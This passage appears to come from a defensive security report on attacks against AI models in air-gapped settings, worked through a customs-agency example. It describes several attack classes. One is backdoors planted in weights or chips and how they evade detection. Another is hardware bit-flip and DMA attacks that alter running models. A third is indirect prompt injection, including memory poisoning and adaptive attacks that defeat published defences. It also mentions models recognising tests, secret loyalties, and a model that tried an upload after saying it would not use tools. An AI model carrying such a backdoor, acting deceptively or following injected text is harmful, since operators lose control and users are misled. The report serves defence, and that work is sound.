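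In the customs example, a company name would make a convenient trigger. It would appear on every invoice without looking suspicious, and the smuggler could stop the attack by shipping under another name.

A backdoor can also steal information if the data can leave the machine. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned*, published in October 2026, demonstrates this on a connected machine. The security company put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba. According to Help Net Security, the company needed only a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. It then ran the model through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which lets a model read files and run commands in a software project. When the trigger phrase appeared, the model sent out the project's credentials.

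Behind an air gap, the same model could not have sent the credentials out, but it could still have misused the tools the agent gave it, for example by deleting or altering files.

The word "abliterated" in ProjectDiscovery's title refers to models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. People find the pattern in the weights that produces refusals and subtract it. Hugging Face hosts such versions of most popular open models, and ProjectDiscovery chose them as its example because they are the most common reason people download altered weights without checking them. An isolated organisation might well want one. For example, a customs office has little use for a model that refuses to discuss how people hide drugs, and an officer who finds an edited version that will discuss it may not check who edited it.

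ProjectDiscovery's demonstration shows that making a backdoored model takes few resources. Because ProjectDiscovery made the model itself, the demonstration can't tell us how many published models contain a backdoor.

### BadEngram

An attacker may need to change only a small part of a model to plant a backdoor. BadEngram, an attack by Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, targets a built-in memory where some newer models look up knowledge from their training. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a memory of this kind, and so does DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Help Net Security reports that the researchers planted a lasting backdoor in a controlled experiment by changing about 0.02 per cent of a model's parameters. In a separate test, they confined a backdoor to the memory of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

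The customs agency's model has 100 billion weights, so 0.02 per cent would be 20 million weights. The original developer's checksum would reveal the change. Without that checksum or a trusted original to compare with, the agency would have to find the 20 million altered weights among the other 99.98 billion, with nothing to mark them as wrong.

### HAMLOCK: half in the weights, half in the chip

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, divided a backdoor between a model and the chip that runs it, so that testing the model alone would reveal nothing. They worked with image classifiers, which assign each picture to a category, on custom-made chips. The attack has three parts:

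1. The attacker alters the weights of up to three neurons, the small units of a network that each combine many inputs into one number. The altered neurons produce an unusually high number when a picture contains the trigger, a small square. The model still puts the picture in the right category.
2. A tiny circuit hidden in the chip monitors those neurons and detects the high numbers.
3. A second circuit then adds a large amount to the score of the attacker's chosen category, so that it beats all the others.

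On an ordinary chip, the altered models put at most 0.6 per cent of the triggered pictures in the attacker's category. On a chip with the hidden circuits, the one-neuron version did so every time and the three-neuron version did so 93 to 100 per cent of the time. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by less than three percentage points.

The usual ways of cleaning a model did not work. Fine-tuning left the one-neuron version fully effective, even when the defender had triggered pictures to train on. The model already classified those pictures correctly, so there were no errors for the training to correct.

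The team estimated from its circuit designs that the additions would take up no more than about 0.1 per cent of the chip's area, which is within normal manufacturing variation. The circuits could also count, so the backdoor might stay inactive until the chip had processed a certain number of pictures. A test on delivery would then miss the backdoor, even if it included the trigger.

HAMLOCK works only if the attacker controls the chip's design or manufacture and knows the model's weights. Amgain and colleagues excluded graphics processors, which run most large language models. In Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight*, HAMLOCK co-author Swarup Bhunia says he expects the method to work for language models on custom chips, but his team is still working on that.

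For now, the attack is mainly a concern for organisations that buy a model and a custom chip as one product. If the customs agency bought such a product, it could not find out how the weights behave on that chip by testing them on another machine.

### Finding a backdoor without trying every trigger

Defenders who have the weights can use them to search for triggers instead of guessing. A method called Neural Cleanse calculates which small change to a picture would push the classifier towards a given category, much as an attacker uses the weights to find a jailbreak. If a very small change is enough for one category, that category may have a backdoor. The calculation is easier for pictures than for text, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a token with a different one.

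Other methods look for unusual activity while the model processes an input. Amgain and colleagues tried several of them on HAMLOCK and on DFBA, an earlier backdoor that is entirely in the weights. The table's HAMLOCK results are for the model without its altered chip, except in the last row, where they tested it with and without the chip.

| Method | What it examines | Result on DFBA | Result on HAMLOCK |
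|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Small changes that force one answer | Detected no models | Detected no models |
| MNTD | Statistical anomalies in the model | Detected no models | Detected no models |
| IBD-PSC | Whether answers stay the same when some weights are scaled up | Caught every triggered picture, with 0.6 to 10% false alarms | No better than guessing |
| TED | Activity inside the network | Caught 81 to 99.8%, with 6 to 8% false alarms | No better than guessing |
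| STRIP and BBCal | Inputs and answers only | Little or no better than guessing | Little or no better than guessing |

The methods that worked on DFBA needed access to the model's internal workings, which operators of open-weight models have. This fits Banerjee and Aarne's view that examining those workings can often reveal backdoors that questioning the model misses.

False alarms would be a problem even then. If the customs agency loaded 300 documents a day and 8 per cent set off an alarm, officers would have 24 to investigate each day, while the smuggler might send one real trigger a month. The agency also can't assume that success rates measured on small image classifiers apply to a language model with 100 billion weights.

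Published work on language models is at an earlier stage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies several properties of backdoors in these models as groundwork for a scanner. According to Vaughan (2026), Huang and colleagues studied whether defenders can remove backdoors from tool-using models without knowing the trigger. Vaughan judges the results encouraging but incomplete.

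*How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a blog post about an earlier demonstration, points out that comparing an altered model with the original shows which weights changed but not what the changes do. The person who made them could claim to have slightly improved or compressed the model. If the original developer planted the backdoor, there may be no clean version to compare with.

The customs agency could instead check the model's results by opening some containers at random, whatever the model recommends. If it opened 3 per cent of them, a smuggler who sent 20 would have about a 46 per cent chance of losing at least one. The agency would not need to know the trigger. But finding drugs in a container that the model passed would not prove that the model had a backdoor, because models also make ordinary mistakes.

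An incident in October 2026 shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis* (Wes, 2026) describes how Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which the AI company Cohere was running in a sandbox, was asked to write a detection rule. The model instead tried to upload a test string to an address on Alibaba's cloud, although it had written in its visible reasoning that it would not use any tools. The sandbox blocked the connection.

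Many people suspected a backdoor because Alibaba had made the model. For *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point replayed the attempted upload 64 times, and Wes reports that the destinations varied. A backdoor planted to collect data would probably send it all to an address its creator controlled, so the variation suggests the model was confused but doesn't rule out a backdoor. The sandbox stopped the upload, whichever explanation is right.

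### Sabotage, simple backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse, from attacks that make it work for somebody else. A saboteur might make the model less intelligent or slower, and the developer could usually detect this with ordinary performance tests. They think sabotage is unlikely at present but plausible once AI matters more to weapons and infrastructure.

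Banerjee and Aarne call the second kind subversion. In its mildest form, a model has a constant political bias, which testers can find by asking enough political questions. A simple backdoor is harder to find because it activates only when its trigger appears. They consider simple backdoors technically feasible now.

Some researchers reserve the term "secret loyalty" for a model that pursues an attacker's interests in many different situations, without needing a trigger, and hides what it is doing. Such a model would be especially useful against an isolated system because it could respond to whatever it found inside, whereas Stuxnet's makers had to design it for one plant's equipment.

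Banerjee and Aarne judge that current models lack the intelligence, independence and awareness of their own situation to do this, but may develop them in the near future. At least the last of these is already improving. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A model with a secret loyalty would need to recognise an inspection in order to behave well during it.

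### The dispute over feasibility

Banerjee and Aarne say that attacks on AI integrity are already happening. In their main example, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. They say this gave users a way to bypass the model's safety rules. If so, one person with no inside access planted a backdoor in a major model. The backdoor was a jailbreak, though, so it mainly helps someone who can already send the model text.

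Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has established how feasible tampering is in practice. They also report the view that security measures will be enough to prevent it.

Considering the attackers separately resolves part of the disagreement. Someone who poisons the public web has to get past the developer's filters, teach the model something useful to the attacker, hope that the behaviour survives months of further training, and hope that the target chooses that model. Souly and colleagues tested only a small part of this sequence, so caution seems right. Someone who publishes an altered version of a finished model can skip nearly all of these steps. ProjectDiscovery has shown that a small team can build such a model, and the main remaining obstacle is getting the target to download it.

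Security measures also work better against some of these attackers than others. A developer's signature can stop an altered model from passing as the original, but it doesn't help if the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data, because the developer would sign the poisoned model too.

Developers try to filter out poisoned documents, but Banerjee and Aarne argue that even excellent filters let too many through. If a filter removed 99.9 per cent of them, an attacker would need to publish about 250,000 for 250 to get past it. Those 250,000 would be a minute fraction of a very large model's training data, but they are a lot to put on the web unnoticed, so the filter would still make the attack much harder. Banerjee and Aarne also assume that 250 documents would be enough for a model with 5 trillion weights, almost 400 times as many as the largest model Souly and colleagues trained.

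Banerjee and Aarne expect governments to be the most likely attackers and doubt that criminals will try, because the financial return is small for the skill required. That may be true of attacks on the biggest developers' models, which they study. A smuggler has a simpler task and a clearer reward, since the profit from one uninspected container could pay for a lot of fine-tuning.

The customs agency can therefore reduce its risk more by choosing its model carefully than by testing it afterwards. If it uses a signed release from an established developer, the remaining danger is mostly a kind of poisoning that nobody has carried out from start to finish. The agency would be relying on the goodwill of an unknown editor if it used an anonymous edited version instead.

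## Can an outsider change a model's weights while it is running?

Even a signed release from an established developer can change after the customs agency checks it. The agency would normally compare the file's checksum when the drive arrives, and perhaps again when the inference server starts. The server then copies the weights from the disk into the accelerator chips' memory and uses that copy for every answer, possibly for months. If somebody alters the copy, the file on the disk still matches its checksum. Restarting the server reloads the original weights, which repairs the model but also erases the evidence.

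An outsider can't normally write to the memory that holds a running model's weights. Researchers have bypassed this restriction by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips, known as Rowhammer, and by taking over other devices in the server that have direct access to its memory.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

A memory chip stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the chip must refresh every row many times a second. Reading a row also slightly disturbs the rows near it. If a program reads one row thousands of times between refreshes, a weak cell nearby can lose enough charge for its bit to flip. The program never writes to the row that changes, so the rule that programs may write only to their own memory doesn't prevent the flip.

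Researchers discovered the problem in ordinary computer memory more than a decade ago. Manufacturers responded with chips that track the most frequently accessed rows and give the adjacent rows an extra refresh. Attackers get past this by also reading many decoy rows, because the chip can track only a few rows at once.

The effect of a flipped bit on a model depends on its position in the weight. A common 16-bit format uses one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f:

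value = ± 2^(e − 15) × (1 + f/1024)

For a weight of 0.5, the fraction f is 0 and the exponent e is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit gives 11110, which is 30, so the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit changes 0.5 only to about 0.5005. A neural network adds up many products of weights and inputs, so a weight 65,536 times too large can dominate its sum.

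### GPUHammer: damage to accuracy

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) of the University of Toronto demonstrated the first attack of this kind on a separate graphics card. They used NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory. They tested four of its memory banks, which are groups of rows within a chip, for about 30 hours each and found eight bits they could flip.

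The team then arranged the card's memory so that an image-recognition model's weights lay on some of these weak cells. Two of the four flips they tried hit the highest exponent bit of a weight. Those flips cut the accuracy of one model, ResNet50, from 80 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent, and the other four models also fell below 1 per cent. The remaining two flips hit the fraction and had almost no effect. The team could not choose which weight to damage, so they made up to 50 attempts per model, but eight were usually enough.

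The attacker in this experiment is an ordinary user whose programs take turns with the victim's model on the same card. The attack works only if error correction, which repairs single wrong bits, is off. The team reported the problem in January 2025, and NVIDIA confirmed it. That July, NVIDIA advised customers to turn error correction on. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that the advice covers workstation and data-centre products from several generations. NVIDIA added that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and its settings, according to The Hacker News (2025).

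Error correction takes up some memory and slowed AI programs by 3 to 10 per cent in the team's tests. Suppose the customs agency ran its 200-gigabyte model on five A6000 cards, which have 240 gigabytes of memory in total. Error correction would use about 15 gigabytes, so the model would still fit, with about 25 gigabytes left over.

### From one flipped bit to control of the host

Three attacks published in 2026 took over the whole server by flipping bits in the card's page tables. These tables translate the memory addresses a program uses into physical locations, which keeps each program within its own memory. If a flipped bit makes one of the attacker's own entries point to another page table, the attacker can edit that table and reach any part of the card's memory.

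From there, an attacker may also be able to reach the host's main memory. A component called an IOMMU is supposed to prevent this by limiting which parts of main memory each device can access. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of the attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, took control of the host only with the IOMMU off. It adds that the IOMMU is commonly off by default on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

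GDDRHammer flipped far more bits on the A6000 than GPUHammer had, by reading memory rows on both sides of the target. GeForge, from a different research team, flipped 202 bits on an A6000 and 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, according to Tom's Hardware. The RTX 3060 demonstration ended with a command line that had full control of the host, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026).

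The third attack, *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026), worked with the IOMMU on. It again used an A6000 with error correction off and started from an ordinary user's program. The NVIDIA driver, which runs on the host with high privileges, trusts some data that the card is allowed to write. The team corrupted that data to make the driver write where it shouldn't, and gained full control of the host.

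They also used their access to the card's memory to copy a language model's weights and steal encryption keys. In another test, they changed one branch (a point where a program chooses between two paths) in the NVIDIA library that does much of a model's arithmetic. Accuracy fell from as much as 80 per cent to zero. The weights were unchanged, so checking them in memory would not have revealed the attack.

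The team told NVIDIA about GPUBreach in November 2025, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice. NVIDIA already advised turning on error correction, which stopped all three attacks. But the team found two cloud companies that rented out cards of this type with error correction off by default.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

GPUThor, which the Toronto group published in September 2026, also works with error correction on. The group found a way to read the rows beside the target far more often than the decoy rows. With error correction off, this caused about 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000 cards.

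That many flips sometimes put two or three wrong bits close together, which defeats error correction. The card stores eight check bits with every 16 bytes of data, enough space for eight 16-bit weights. The check bits let it repair one wrong bit and detect two. Three wrong bits can produce the same pattern in the check bits as a single error somewhere else. The card then flips a fourth bit that was correct, records a successful correction and continues running.

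Lin and colleagues tested this on an A6000 with error correction on. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the card detected but couldn't repair, and one triple error that it missed. The missed error was enough to give them full control of the host, even with the IOMMU on. The detected errors were useful too, because the card takes up to 10 milliseconds to stop the programs running on it, and with the IOMMU off the team could take over the host in less than 1 millisecond.

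Error correction still makes the attack much slower. With it off, GPUThor took control of the host in about a minute on each of the four cards, including the time to find weak cells. With it on, the preparation took about four days on the A6000. The team couldn't turn error correction on for the other three cards, which they rented from a cloud company. One missed error on one card also doesn't show how common such errors are.

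An attacker who just wants to stop the system only needs to cause errors that are detected. Each one shuts down everything on the card until somebody resets it, and the team could cause about one an hour. They estimated that this could keep a cloud server out of action for five and a half hours a day.

The team reported GPUThor to NVIDIA in April 2026 and agreed not to publish until 25 August. That day OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing among research institutions, told its members that NVIDIA had issued updated guidance. The attack had no CVE number, so an operator who tracks flaws only through the CVE catalogue could miss it.

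The table compares the five attacks. The flip counts come from the GPUThor paper and are all for the A6000 with error correction off.

| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Most serious result | Works with error correction on? | Works with the IOMMU on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Model accuracy below 1% | No | Does not involve the host |
| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | No | Yes |
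| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | No | No |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | Yes | Yes |

Operators can watch for an attack in progress because the card counts the errors it corrects. A sudden rise in errors on a card that normally has none would be a good reason to investigate. The counter is less useful in a long attack. Lin and colleagues found that it largely stops increasing after a few thousand errors.

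### Is data-centre memory affected?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated Rowhammer on the memory in current data-centre accelerators. These chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips. GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100, which has an older version called HBM2e, and GPUThor found none on the A30, which has HBM2. Neither paper tested HBM3 or HBM3e, the versions in current use.

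This does not prove that the memory is safe. HBM2e and HBM3 have error correction built into the memory chips, which could hide single flips from the researchers. Other researchers caused flips in laboratory tests on HBM2 chips outside a graphics card, after about 20,000 reads of a row. Built-in correction has failed to protect DDR5, the current type of main memory in servers. The GPUBreach paper (Lin et al.) reports that a notice from NVIDIA suggests its Hopper and Blackwell generations may be affected.

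GPUThor caused no flips on some GDDR6 cards: the A10, L4 and L40, and the workstation cards that succeeded the A4000 to A6000. The danger is therefore proven only for certain workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6 memory. A small organisation like the customs agency is more likely to own those than a large data centre is.

### What Rowhammer adds to an attack on an isolated system

All five attacks start with the attacker's own program running on the card, so sending questions to the model isn't enough. On an air-gapped system, the program could arrive in a malicious package or in the custom code that comes with some models, or an authorised user could run it.

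Malicious code already inside the inference server can change the weights directly, without Rowhammer. Rowhammer matters when the operator has confined the code to a restricted account or a container, or when several organisations share the same cards. In those cases, it could let a program with few permissions take control of the host. Some data-centre cards can divide their memory between users so that no two share a bank, which would prevent one user from flipping another's bits.

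Rowhammer is also harder to rehearse than most attacks, because weak cells differ from chip to chip. An attacker who owns the same model of card can perfect the method but can't learn which bits will flip on the target. The planted program would have to find those bits itself, which it could do without an outside connection, but days of searching might noticeably slow the model's answers.

### Eclypsium's demonstration

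Many devices in a server can read and write its memory without going through the main processor, an ability called direct memory access. One is the data processing unit (DPU), a processor on some network cards that handles traffic for the server. An attacker who controls such a device may not need Rowhammer to change the model's weights.

In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium demonstrated such an attack on an NVIDIA computing platform. CNN's account, in Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, describes two changes to a model's answers. The researchers remotely altered the weights so that a model gave a much higher probability of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the researchers said the user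 would notice nothing.

The attacker generally has to be on a network that can reach either the DPU or the server's management controller. According to CNN, one way to get in is through controller flaws that security researcher HD Moore disclosed in the summer of 2026. Certain security settings also have to be off. CNN did not report which settings, which model the researchers used, or how much the probability changed.

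NVIDIA called the scenarios hypothetical and said they were nothing new to the industry. It added that strong memory-access protections can block the attack. The usual one is the IOMMU, though NVIDIA's quoted reply does not name it. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said their effectiveness depends on how operators configure and use them. Both can be right, because an attack that these protections block still threatens systems where they are turned off.

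Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject, and its *Hardware Security for AI Infrastructure* (2026) promotes a product that checks the firmware of AI servers for tampering. But two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN considered them credible. One, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks through direct memory access, which supports both Eclypsium's results and NVIDIA's claim that the attacks were nothing new.

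An air gap would keep a distant attacker away from the DPU, but not someone already on the isolated network. A replacement network card with altered firmware might be able to change the weights without a live connection. CNN's account doesn't cover that possibility.

### Random damage and targeted control

GPUHammer shows that an attacker can ruin an image model with one badly placed bit flip, but not that they can choose the model's answers. If the customs agency's model started writing nonsense, the agency could restart it from the copy on disk. Such damage might suit a saboteur, but it would not help the smuggler any more than the gibberish backdoor would.

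To choose the model's answers using only bit flips, an attacker would have to flip particular bits. Even with GPUThor, the team found only about 114,000 bits per gigabyte of the A6000's memory that could flip, or about one in 75,000. The attacker would have to move the model around in memory until each chosen bit lay on a cell that flips in the right direction. This is manageable for one bit but much harder for many at once.

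Other researchers have looked for changes that need very few flips. In *PrisonBreak*, Coalson and colleagues report jailbreaking large language models with at most 25 targeted flips. Li and colleagues claim in the title of a 2025 paper that a single flip is enough to put a backdoor in a neural network. A backdoor would help the smuggler more than a jailbreak would, but a flip that works on one network may not work on a language model with 100 billion weights.

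The page-table attacks offer an easier way to control the model's answers. An attacker who can write to all of the card's memory can replace any weight with any number, wherever the weak cells are. They could prepare and test the changes on their own copy of an open-weight model, then have a planted program write them into the running one. The BadEngram backdoor altered a share of its model's weights equivalent to 20 million weights in the agency's model, and changing that many would require writing only 40 megabytes.

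No one has published a demonstration of that whole sequence. GPUBreach read a language model's weights and sabotaged the arithmetic used to run it, but did not install a backdoor. Eclypsium came closer by changing a model's answers on chosen subjects, although CNN did not report whether the model's other answers stayed normal.

The agency could look for such changes by regularly computing a checksum of the weights in memory. The checksum would also need to cover the program code on the card, since GPUBreach did not change the weights. An attacker who controls the host could still fake the result unless the evidence comes from hardware they can't alter, as attestation is meant to ensure.

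## Can text alone take control of a model that is cut off from the attacker?

A smuggler could mislead a customs agency's model with a sentence in an invoice. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions come from somebody other than the user. The attacker needs no malicious file, no flaw in the inference server and no access to the chips. A checksum of the weights in memory would not reveal the attack, because the weights would be unchanged.

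### Why models confuse instructions with data

When an officer asks the customs model to list the goods on an invoice, software joins the agency's standing instructions, the officer's question and the text of the invoice into one sequence of tokens. The chat template marks where each part begins, but the model processes all the tokens in the same way. No separate mechanism stops the model from following an instruction in the invoice, so whether it does depends on its training.

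The standard remedy for SQL injection, which keeps the user's text separate from the command, doesn't work for language models. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* that a prompt is free-form language, so software can't check it against a fixed format as it can a database entry. A filter that deleted every instruction would also remove legitimate ones, such as a request in a genuine invoice to return a form or contact a shipping agent.

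Developers also train models to give the operator's instructions priority over text from elsewhere. According to *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026), models generally do this but remain vulnerable to sophisticated injections.

### What an attacker can do without seeing a reply

The smuggler writes the text once, and the agency's staff carry it across the air gap with the day's documents. The simplest result is a misleading answer, which the model can give without any tools. It might leave an item out of a translation or describe a suspicious consignment as routine.

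If the model has tools, the text might make it use one. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes making a model use a tool the user never asked for from making it use the right tool with values the attacker chose. In the customs system, an attacker might use the first method to delete a company from the inspection list and the second to record a false weight.

An attacker who is cut off from a model doesn't know what its users will ask, and the success of an attack can depend heavily on how precise their requests are. Ma and colleagues compared requests that named the action and every detail, requests that named only the action, and requests that told the model to do whatever a document required. They then tried an attack text written in advance and never revised, which most closely matches the position of an attacker who gets no reply. Against GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller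 model, with no defences, it succeeded on 87.5 per cent of the vaguest requests, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent for the two more precise kinds. A user who asks for the declared weight on a customs form is therefore safer than one who tells the model to deal with the paperwork.

The choice of model matters even more, since the same text succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time overall against Claude Haiku 4.5. But an attacker can also improve the text. Ma and colleagues had another model rewrite it over six rounds, telling it only whether each version had worked. The smuggler would need a shipment for every attempt at the port, but could practise on a copy of the model if the agency uses an open-weight one.

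#### Leaving text in memory

Some systems save notes from one session and retrieve them in later ones. If the model writes the attacker's text into those notes, the attack can continue after the officer deletes the invoice.

*MemoryDojo* (2026) studies an attacker much like the smuggler. This attacker can alter something the model reads in one session, but not the users' requests, the memory software or anything the model's tools return later. The system saves the altered text as part of that session's record, and the model retrieves it in another session. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) adds that such an attack doesn't need to trigger a harmful tool at the start, because the saved text can later influence how the model handles files, runs code or uses tools.

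Suppose the customs model saved a note that a certain importer was trustworthy. Restarting the server would not remove the note, and checking the weights and software would not reveal it, because it is stored as ordinary data.

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover this kind of attack, probably partly because they examine documents as they arrive, while a saved note later looks like the system's own work. The agency could turn off memory while the model reads outsiders' documents. If it needs the memory, it could store the name of the source document with every note, so that officers can find and delete all notes from a suspicious document.

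### EchoLeak and the outbound link

The best-documented injection attack on a widely used product is EchoLeak, which the security company Aim Security demonstrated on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files. The researchers sent an email whose instructions looked like ordinary business text, and Microsoft's injection filter did not catch it. When the user later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents and followed the email's instructions. Its answer contained an outside web address with confidential data encoded in it. The user's program automatically requested that address, sending the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

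Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both companies made it public in June. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. The flaw was in a real product, but Microsoft knew of no case in which anyone had used it against a customer.

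On an air-gapped system, a similar email could still make the model collect confidential files and put them in an answer. The last step would fail because the request for the outside address couldn't leave the system. The attacker also couldn't send new instructions in response to what the model found, have it fetch malware, or make it email outsiders. Misleading answers, misused internal tools and poisoned memory remain dangers because they need no outbound link.

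Information may also still get out slowly. If customs officers used the model to draft replies to importers, an injected instruction could make it include internal information in a letter that an officer then posted to the smuggler. On a classified network with many users, the model might show one organisation's documents to another without anything leaving the network.

Operators of private networks need a firewall that blocks outgoing connections from the AI servers as well as the office computers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a related attack, Shadowleak, on a ChatGPT research tool with access to a user's email. The request that carried the data out came from the service's servers, so monitoring the user's computer might not have revealed it.

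### Defences that try to recognise or resist the text

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Most of the defences address prompt injection, and a couple mainly address jailbreaks. Their developers had usually tested them with a fixed set of known attacks, and most had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. Some came from programs that repeatedly revised an attack and kept the best versions. Others came from people in an online competition with more than 500 participants.

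Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the results of the automated attacks on eight of them.

| Defence | What it does | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text according to where it came from | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
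| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Use a separate program to detect injected instructions | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model again with a harmless request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

Some of these defences had looked excellent against fixed attacks, which succeeded as little as 1 per cent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a success rate of 2 per cent. In a selected set of cases that both the automated search and the human competitors attempted, the search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the competitors collectively succeeded in every case.

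The attackers could try again after a failure, and when they attacked a detector, their program received its confidence score after each attempt. A smuggler outside an air gap would have neither advantage. But some of these detectors are public, so a smuggler who knew which one the customs agency used could get the same scores from a copy. Keeping the defence secret may not protect the operator either, since the attack on MELON succeeded 76 per cent of the time without any knowledge of the defence.

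Ma and colleagues found the same weakness with their six-round attack, which needed far fewer resources. PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely on GPT-4o-mini, but the revised texts succeeded 28 per cent of the time. On Gemini 2.5 Flash they succeeded only 4.6 per cent of the time, so the result again depended on the model. With PIGuard, the models also completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks, because it removed harmless text that they needed.

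The vaguest requests were the hardest to protect. On GPT-4o-mini, 46 to 54 per cent of the revised attacks on such requests got past three different filters. If the user has told the model to do whatever the document requires, the attacker can write the harmful action as an ordinary entry in the document, and a filter that looks for suspicious commands may miss it. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against careless attackers. The customs agency could use one for that purpose, but shouldn't rely on it against a prepared attacker.

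### Limiting what the text can cause

A safer approach is to assume that some injected text will get through and restrict what it can do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the model that plans the work from the model that reads outsiders' text. Suppose an officer asks the customs system to compare the weight on an invoice with the importer's past declarations, and to add the consignment to the inspection list if the difference is large:

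1. A planning model sees the officer's request but not the invoice. It writes a short program that lists the steps and the tools to use.
2. A second model reads the invoice and returns the weight. It has no access to tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of which values came from the invoice. The agency can set rules about where those values may go.

Text in the invoice never reaches the planning model, so it can't add a step such as deleting the importer's records. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with a sandbox that permits email, where a model can send any plausible message, including one that contains stolen data. CaMeL can check where the contents of each message came from. The paper also warns that CaMeL's programs use a form of Python, whose flexibility makes it hard to prove that data can't leak, and suggests a simpler language designed for the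 purpose.

Even with CaMeL, injected text could make the second model report a weight different from the one printed on the invoice. The program would then leave the consignment off the list, which is all the smuggler needs. This is called branch steering, because the attacker influences which of the program's existing steps run without adding new ones. The agency could reduce the danger by using weights from its own scales in the comparison.

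#### How well CaMeL works

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where several AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) share the work. They ran 949 attacks on each of five models in simulated offices, banks, chat services and travel agencies, without setting any of the optional rules about where data may go. Multi-CaMeL, in the last column, is their extension of CaMeL.

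| Model | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that this may only reflect the attacks they used, since stronger adaptive attacks had some success against every leading model in a large trial. The zero attack success rates with CaMeL are easier to believe because its design explains them, but no successes in 949 attempts is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4 per cent.

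This security makes the system less useful. On a separate set of 112 professional tasks with no attacks, CaMeL lowered the agents' completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. This is partly because the planning model has to write its program before seeing any of the data. Multi-CaMeL lowered the completion rate by another 3.2 points on average. A weaker model on limited hardware would probably lose more.

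Ma and colleagues compared CaMeL with nine other defences. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but on four of their five models it reduced success on ordinary tasks more than any other defence did. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict what a model may do, reduced that success by at most seven points. In the main comparison, neither let through more than 11 per cent of attacks on any kind of request. Ma helped to develop ROPE, so an independent test of it would be valuable.

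These tests simulated connected workplaces, so the exact percentages may not apply to an isolated document reader. The customs agency has an advantage because its officers repeat a few tasks. Engineers could write and check the programs once instead of having a model plan each request.

### Can one AI system influence another?

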